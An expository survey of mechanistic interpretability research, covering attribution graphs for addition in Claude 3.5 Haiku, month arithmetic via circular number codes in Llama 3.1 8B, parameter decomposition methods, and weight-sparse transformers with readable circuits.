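In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced the steps behind individual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, and drew each one as an attribution graph. The method works as follows:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the MLPs' outputs from their inputs. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.
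2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. The result is called the replacement model.
3. For one prompt, keep the attention weights fixed at their values in the original model, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later feature and to the answer.
5. Remove the features and connections that have little influence on the answer.

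Step 3 makes step 4 simple. With the attention weights and a rescaling factor fixed, everything between two features is linear, so

contribution of feature s to feature t = activation of s × strength of the connection from s to t

The input to t is the sum of these contributions, including those from the error terms, the prompt's tokens and a constant.

Without error terms, the best replacement model for a smaller test model chose the same next token as the original on only about half of a varied set of prompts. With error terms, a replacement model matches the original exactly on the prompt being studied, but only by construction. Suppose an MLP adds 10 to the score of an answer and the features account for 7. The error term supplies the other 3, and the graph doesn't show where that 3 came from.

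A full graph is too large to read, so the researchers rank its nodes by their total influence on the answer, both direct and through other nodes, and keep the most influential ones until they cover a chosen share of that influence. They report that this usually makes the graph about ten times smaller while losing about 20 percent of the behaviour it explains. They then group similar features by hand. Because the researchers choose both the cut-off and the groups, someone else could draw a different graph from the same prompt.

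Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers increase or suppress a group of features in the original and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. They said the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

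The graph for 36 + 59 has two main parallel paths. One path estimates the sum. Its features respond to a number near 36 and another near 60, and lead to a feature for sums of about 92. The other path determines the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. The estimate can be rough because numbers that end in 5 are 10 apart. The nearest one to 92 is 95, and any estimate from 91 to 99 would have given the same answer.

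When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. Nothing in the graph corresponds to that sequence of steps. The model presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations and to perform it by a different method.

The last-digit feature was also active outside sums, for example when the model predicted the year of a journal volume from the volume's number. This is evidence that the model reuses the feature across tasks rather than memorising each sum separately.

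It is less certain that the model itself looks up 6 + 9 in a table. Like the latent for blue squares, a feature for "6 plus 9" could be a combination that the transcoder created, in this case from a smoother calculation on a circle. In a toy example that Anthropic researchers published later in 2025, a transcoder gave one frequently repeated input its own feature, although the network treated that input like any other.

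Fixing the attention weights also leaves unexplained why the model attended to particular tokens. Singh and colleagues note that replacement models for large language models are difficult to evaluate because nobody knows the correct features. Some researchers also doubt that a replacement model is always needed. Arora and others argued in 2025 that circuits in language models are already sparse when described in terms of ordinary neurons, and the next study of addition supports this claim.

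### Adding months in base 10

Llama 3.1 8B can answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that the model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, gets 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle, which might suggest that it would move six places around the circle instead.

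If the model answers questions about months by moving around a circle of twelve, its intermediate result should be the same for three months and fifteen months after a given month. If it adds ordinary numbers, the two results should differ by 12. Feucht and colleagues transferred the model's intermediate result from a question about months into an ordinary sum. The model then output the number expected from ordinary addition, such as 14 for six months after August, more than 60 percent of the time, counting outputs that were exactly 100 higher. It never output a month, and results that lead to the same month, such as 9 and 21, stayed distinct.

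The experiment also explained some of the model's mistakes. When the model wrongly answered a question about months, such as which month is twenty months after October, the transferred result was still the right sum in 63 percent of cases. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month.

The extra 100 is a useful clue because a code made of circles with periods up to 100 can't distinguish 14 from 114, which are at the same place on every circle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs to represent hundreds when it works with months, because the sums are small.

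Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons that do the adding. They found 28 in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of that layer's MLP, which fell into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Removing these neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent, while removing all the layer's other MLP neurons instead left accuracy at 86 percent. Removing only the two neurons with period 2, which track whether the answer is odd or even, made the model favour neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity.

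This is the most complete of the four explanations of addition, because it connects the representation to particular neurons and tests both. It also suggests why researchers had trouble finding a carry-one variable in the same model, since adding angles on circles does not require a carry. But Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, did not explain how it converts 14 to February, and had to make the circles' signal ten times stronger than normal to steer the answer. Each neuron in a gated MLP like Llama's multiplies two quantities, which could be how the model combines two numbers. About 17 of the 28 neurons clearly used one quantity for each input on questions about months, weekdays and hours, but none did so on ordinary sums. How the model combines the numbers in an ordinary sum is therefore still partly unexplained.

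### When a list is the right explanation

A list of heuristics can take many bits to write down. In Othello, 960 lines can make a move legal, counting every playable square, direction and number of trapped discs. Each line includes the empty square, the trapped discs and the disc at the far end, which is about 4.5 squares on average. At 8 bits per square (6 for its location and 2 for its state), the full list takes about 35,000 bits. A program that loops over the squares and directions and applies the same test might take a few hundred bits.

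The program is clearly better for a researcher who only wants to predict legal moves, but it would be a poor description of the mechanism if the network has separate neurons for separate lines. The program could still describe these neurons briefly if every line had the same kind, because it would need only a single template and a rule for copying it. Such a network would be running one algorithm in parallel. The description gets longer when neurons depart from the template, as the A4 neuron does by ignoring who owns B4 and C4, because each departure needs its own entry. A list is the right explanation when no template accounts for most of its entries and the user needs to know about the parts as well as the output.

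For addition, the gap is much smaller. A table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries and takes about 76,000 bits. A table of last digits has only 100 entries and takes about 332 bits, and the rough estimate adds a little more. So the method in the Haiku graph is not much longer than the one taught in school, and we can't infer much about its complexity from the fact that it is called a heuristic.

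An interchange intervention could separate some of these explanations. Take 36 + 59 as the base and 32 + 51 as the source, and swap only the part that handles the last digits:

| Explanation | What the swap brings in | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| School method | A last digit of 3 and no carry | 83 |
| Rough size and last digit | A last digit of 3 | 93 |
| Circles | Positions for 3 on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 | 93 |

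The last two explanations agree because the short periods determine the last digit and the longer ones determine the approximate size. One could distinguish them by slightly damaging the part of the model that computes the last digit. If the model uses a table, losing the entry for 6 + 9 should affect only sums with those last digits. If it uses circles, losing a neuron should impair many sums, as removing the two parity neurons did in Llama.

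The most informative Othello positions are those where a local rule gives the wrong result, such as a move to A4 that traps discs in a different line. An exact algorithm would handle these as easily as any others, but a network that relies on local rules should need more layers to compute the board correctly, or sometimes fail. Othello-GPT's rare illegal predictions, about one in 10,000, are a natural place to start.

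## Splitting weights and training sparse ones: simplicity in the parameters

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders describe a network's activations, but they either leave out the weights that produce those activations or replace them with a different kind of function. The dictionaries they learn also change with dictionary size and random seed. Some researchers therefore look for simplicity in the weights, either by splitting an ordinary network's weights into simple parts or by training a new network with very few nonzero weights.

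### Splitting the weights into parts

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, looks for parts that add up to this list. Each part is as long as the full list, so it can include pieces of several neurons, attention heads or layers. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. One part could hold all of these weights, and removing that part should not change the network's output on inputs where the fact is irrelevant.

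Countless sets of parts add up to the same weights. Braun and colleagues choose among them using the minimum description length principle, which they turn into three losses:

- Faithfulness: the mean squared difference between θ and P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C
- Minimality: D(f(x; θ), f(x; κ(x)))
- Simplicity: the sum of |λ|^p over all the parts in use, with p between 0 and 1

Here θ is the original list of weights, the Ps are the parts, and f(x; θ) is the network's output on input x. The method estimates how much each part affects that output and adds up only the k most influential parts to get κ(x). D measures how much the output changes when κ(x) replaces θ. The λs are the singular values of a part's weight matrices. They measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions, and penalising them favours low-rank matrices. The simplest kind, a rank-one matrix, responds to a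 single input direction and produces output along a single direction.

Each loss rules out a different kind of useless decomposition. Without the faithfulness loss, the parts could reproduce the outputs using weights unrelated to the network's own. Without the minimality loss, the method could split the weights arbitrarily. Without the simplicity loss, the whole network could count as one part, so no input would need more than one.

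### Five features in two dimensions

Braun and colleagues tested the method on a toy model that squeezes five inputs through two dimensions and then tries to restore them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has two rows and five columns, with one column for each input. Few inputs are active at once, and training arranges the columns like the corners of a regular pentagon.

Suppose each column has length 1 and every entry of b is −0.31. If only the first input is active, with a value of 1, then WᵀWx is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). Adding b and replacing negative values with zero gives (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). If we set the other four columns of W to zero, WᵀWx becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) but the output stays the same, so the first column is enough for this input.

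The obvious parts are therefore five matrices, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere. They add up to W, each has rank one, and each input needs only its own matrix. Standard factorisation methods such as singular value decomposition can't find these five parts, because they give at most two for a matrix with two rows.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition found parts that matched the columns with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, although the parts were only 89 percent as long. Training was brittle in this small model, and the researchers had to change how they estimated each part's influence. A version with 40 inputs and 10 dimensions worked better, with a similarity of 0.996 and parts 94 percent as long as the columns.

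Another toy model computed 100 functions with 50 neurons, and the method found a part for each function. The output barely changed when the researchers removed half the parts but kept those for the active inputs, and it changed a lot when they removed those too. Some parts also contributed slightly to computing another function, which was more common when the 50 neurons were spread over two layers.

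### From toy models to a language model

Storing many parts that are each as large as the network is too expensive for a language model. A successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, build on this method. A second network predicts how important each part is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. To test the prediction g, the method runs the original network with the part's strength set to

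m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while a part with an importance of 0 can have any strength. Training penalises high importance values, and it also penalises any change in the output.

The random strengths matter because parts can cancel each other out. Suppose one part adds 5 to an answer's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant parts together would not detect them. Removing only one changes the score, which shows that both matter. The random strengths also prevent the method from creating a separate part for every training example. Such parts could reproduce every output if only one were ever on, but they would interfere with each other when several were partly on.

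However, random sampling rarely finds the most damaging combination, so the 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, also searches for the values of r that change the output most. It adds a penalty for parts that perform several unrelated functions. The penalty for a part that is important for n tokens is about n × log₂(1 + n). If a part performs two functions, each on a different 250 tokens, its penalty is 500 × log₂ 501, or about 4,480. Two separate parts would have a total penalty of about 3,990.

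Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on ordinary text. They split its 24 non-embedding weight matrices into 38,912 parts. Only 9,972 of these were important often enough to count as in use, and an average of 205 were important for any one token.

This shortens the description of what the network does with each token, but not the description of the whole network. Each part contains 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix. The parts in use therefore contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with about 28 million in the 24 original matrices.

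Many parts respond to recognisable kinds of text, such as the word "it" or conjunctions like "and" and "but". Others involve several attention heads working together. In one layer, one query part and one key part together make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query part greatly reduced this attention, while removing any other query part in the layer had little effect. Researchers who take heads as their units would usually attribute this behaviour to one previous-token head.

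### How well the parts hold up

Bushnaq and colleagues first checked how well the parts reproduce the network's predictions. The last column shows how much of its training the original network needed to reach the same loss as the parts.

| Parts left on | Loss | Share of original training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important parts, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
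| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The adversarial test gave worse results. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination of supposedly unimportant parts, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original outputs was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, so some combinations still severely damage the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. Each idle part adds a little noise, which normally cancels out, but an adversary can choose a combination of parts whose noise adds up, much like the worst case in the compact proofs. They try to prevent this by making the adversary use the same combination on many texts, but they have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough.

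They also compared the parts with transcoders trained on the same network. With the same number of active items, the parts gave a lower loss than transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's activations. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the transcoders to reproduce the final output instead, but those transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained in. For example, transcoders that had learned to work with the errors of earlier transcoders did much worse on error-free inputs.

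The strongest evidence that the parts are natural categories comes from enlarging the dictionary. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave the method eight times as many parts, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the transcoders used nearly all of any extra capacity. In a single-layer transcoder with 4,000 items, 57 percent had more than one match in a version with 32,000. The equivalent figure for the weight parts was 2.7 percent.

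The results across random seeds are less encouraging, because the method seems to find a consistent number of parts but not the same ones. When each part was matched with the most similar part from a run with a different seed, the average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the directions that parts read from and 0.48 for the directions they write to. For single-layer transcoders, it was 0.81 when they were trained in the usual way and 0.44 when they were trained on the final output.

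### Six parts or 150

For "The princess lost", the network predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of parts that could make this prediction. When they turned off everything else, six parts were enough, and the probability rose to 0.895. These parts form two pathways. One carries information about gender from "princess" to "lost", and the other recognises "lost" as a verb that a pronoun could follow.

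This explanation is short, readable and accurate. Its six parts are enough to produce "her", but they don't include the parts that suppress other predictions. When an adversary could turn some of the other parts back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. In the same test, a set of 150 parts that the researchers chose to withstand such an adversary gave "her" a probability of 0.443.

Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the earlier work on circuits. A similar problem arose with the indirect-object circuit, which sometimes outscored the full network because the test had removed parts that worked against the right answer. The size of the larger set still depends on how hard the adversary searches and how heavily the method penalises extra parts, so that set isn't simply the correct one. The six parts may be the better explanation for someone who wants to know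 how gender reaches the pronoun, as long as they don't assume that the rest of the network does nothing.

The researchers also tried to edit the network by changing a single part. They chose one that is important at the start of text emoticons and changed its output so that the network would predict a surprised face. This worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. They concede that they picked an easy case.

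### Short descriptions of weights are only a proxy

A short list of parts can still describe a complicated computation, because the network also applies non-linear functions. Suppose one part adds 3 to a neuron's input and another subtracts 2. The neuron replaces negative values with zero, so it outputs 3 with the first part alone, 0 with the second alone and 1 with both. So we can't work out what the parts do together just from the effect of each one separately.

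Low rank can be misleading too. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network in which 64 small circuits share layers of only 21 neurons. Groups of eight circuits read from or write to the same neurons, so the eight can add up to a single rank-one matrix and, measured by rank, look as simple as one circuit. The penalty on frequently used parts helps with this case, but the researchers expect there may be others they haven't identified.

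They concede that minimising the description length of the weights is only a proxy for their goal, a short description of the computation. They also say that nobody has a principled, general-purpose measure of how simple a part's computation is. Their diagrams of the princess prompt show how strongly one part influences another, but not the function that connects them, so a diagram alone isn't enough to calculate the network's output. A preliminary analysis suggests that the parts interact more simply than they might have, but the researchers don't regard this as settled.

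### Training a network with few weights

Researchers can force a network to be simple during training instead of searching a finished one for simple parts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with transformers that predict Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. The sparsest networks ended up with about one non-zero weight in 1,000. With so few connections, a neuron can read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many of them.

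They then looked for circuits on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. Their pruning method has three steps:

1. Give every node a switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream.
2. When a switch is off, fix the node at its average activation over the training data.
3. Use gradient descent to find the switches that keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right token.

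A circuit's size is the number of non-zero weights connecting its remaining nodes. When a sparse and a dense network had about the same loss on ordinary code, the sparse network's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. Keeping only the circuit active preserved performance on the task, while removing just the circuit severely damaged it.

Those two tests support sufficiency and necessity, but the six parts for "her" also worked with everything else off. A stricter test would turn other nodes back on in various combinations. Gao and colleagues say full confidence will require some form of causal scrubbing.

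### Closing a quotation mark

In one task, the network has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works as follows:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds positively to both kinds of opening quote. Another responds positively to a double quote and negatively to a single quote.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the last token attends to the opening quote.
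3. The head uses the other neuron's signal as its value, so it copies the type of quote to the last token, where the network predicts the matching mark.

The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have only 41 connections to the whole network, so someone could examine all of them without knowing about the task in advance.

A circuit for deciding whether a list needs one closing bracket or two led to a more surprising prediction. One head measures nesting by averaging an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head applies a threshold to the average. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than the 0.1 that one opening bracket gives in 10 tokens. The network should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues found that the unpruned network does make this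 mistake. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment.

Some circuits were less tidy. The list circuit's channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, not counting some components that the researchers left out of their description. In harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

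Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and to run as dense networks of similar ability. For a network of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the network wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both. However, Gao and colleagues have struggled to keep networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

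The wider network doesn't have a shorter description, because the description must also record where the non-zero weights are. Recording each position takes about 11 bits if one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, and about 15 bits if one in 10,000 is. A network can therefore have small circuits for particular tasks but a longer description overall.

### From sparse networks to dense ones

A simple circuit in a sparse network doesn't show that a dense network contains the same one, since training forced the sparse network to be simple. Gao and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that the two kinds of network share circuits. Dense networks of similar ability make the same mistake on long lists, and both kinds mostly do badly at predicting the same tokens. But a dense network could fail on long lists for other reasons.

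For a closer comparison, they trained a sparse network together with bridges to an existing four-layer dense network. At each layer, one part of the bridge converts dense activations into sparse ones, and another converts them back. Training rewards the two networks when a computation can start in one and finish in the other with little change to the output.

They then took a sparse channel that records the type of quote, changed its value from "double" to "single", and carried the change across the bridge. The dense network became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. Changing a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon also had the expected effect on the dense network, but the effect was weaker.

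These experiments show that the sparse network can help researchers find directions that control the dense one. They are weaker evidence about how the dense network normally works, because a bridge is a learned map, and parasite features show that such maps can control an output through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. The bridges were trained on ordinary code rather than on the two tasks, though, which makes an accidental match less likely. Removing the corresponding direction from the dense network would be a useful further test.

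Parameter decomposition avoids this problem because it works on the dense network's own weights, but so far only for a small network. With sparse networks, though, researchers already know which units to study. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of their non-zero weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of the dense networks tested for comparison. The paper suggests that the same approach could work on dense networks once researchers find the right units for their weights. The parts Bushnaq and colleagues found are candidates, but a different random seed would have produced a noticeably different set.
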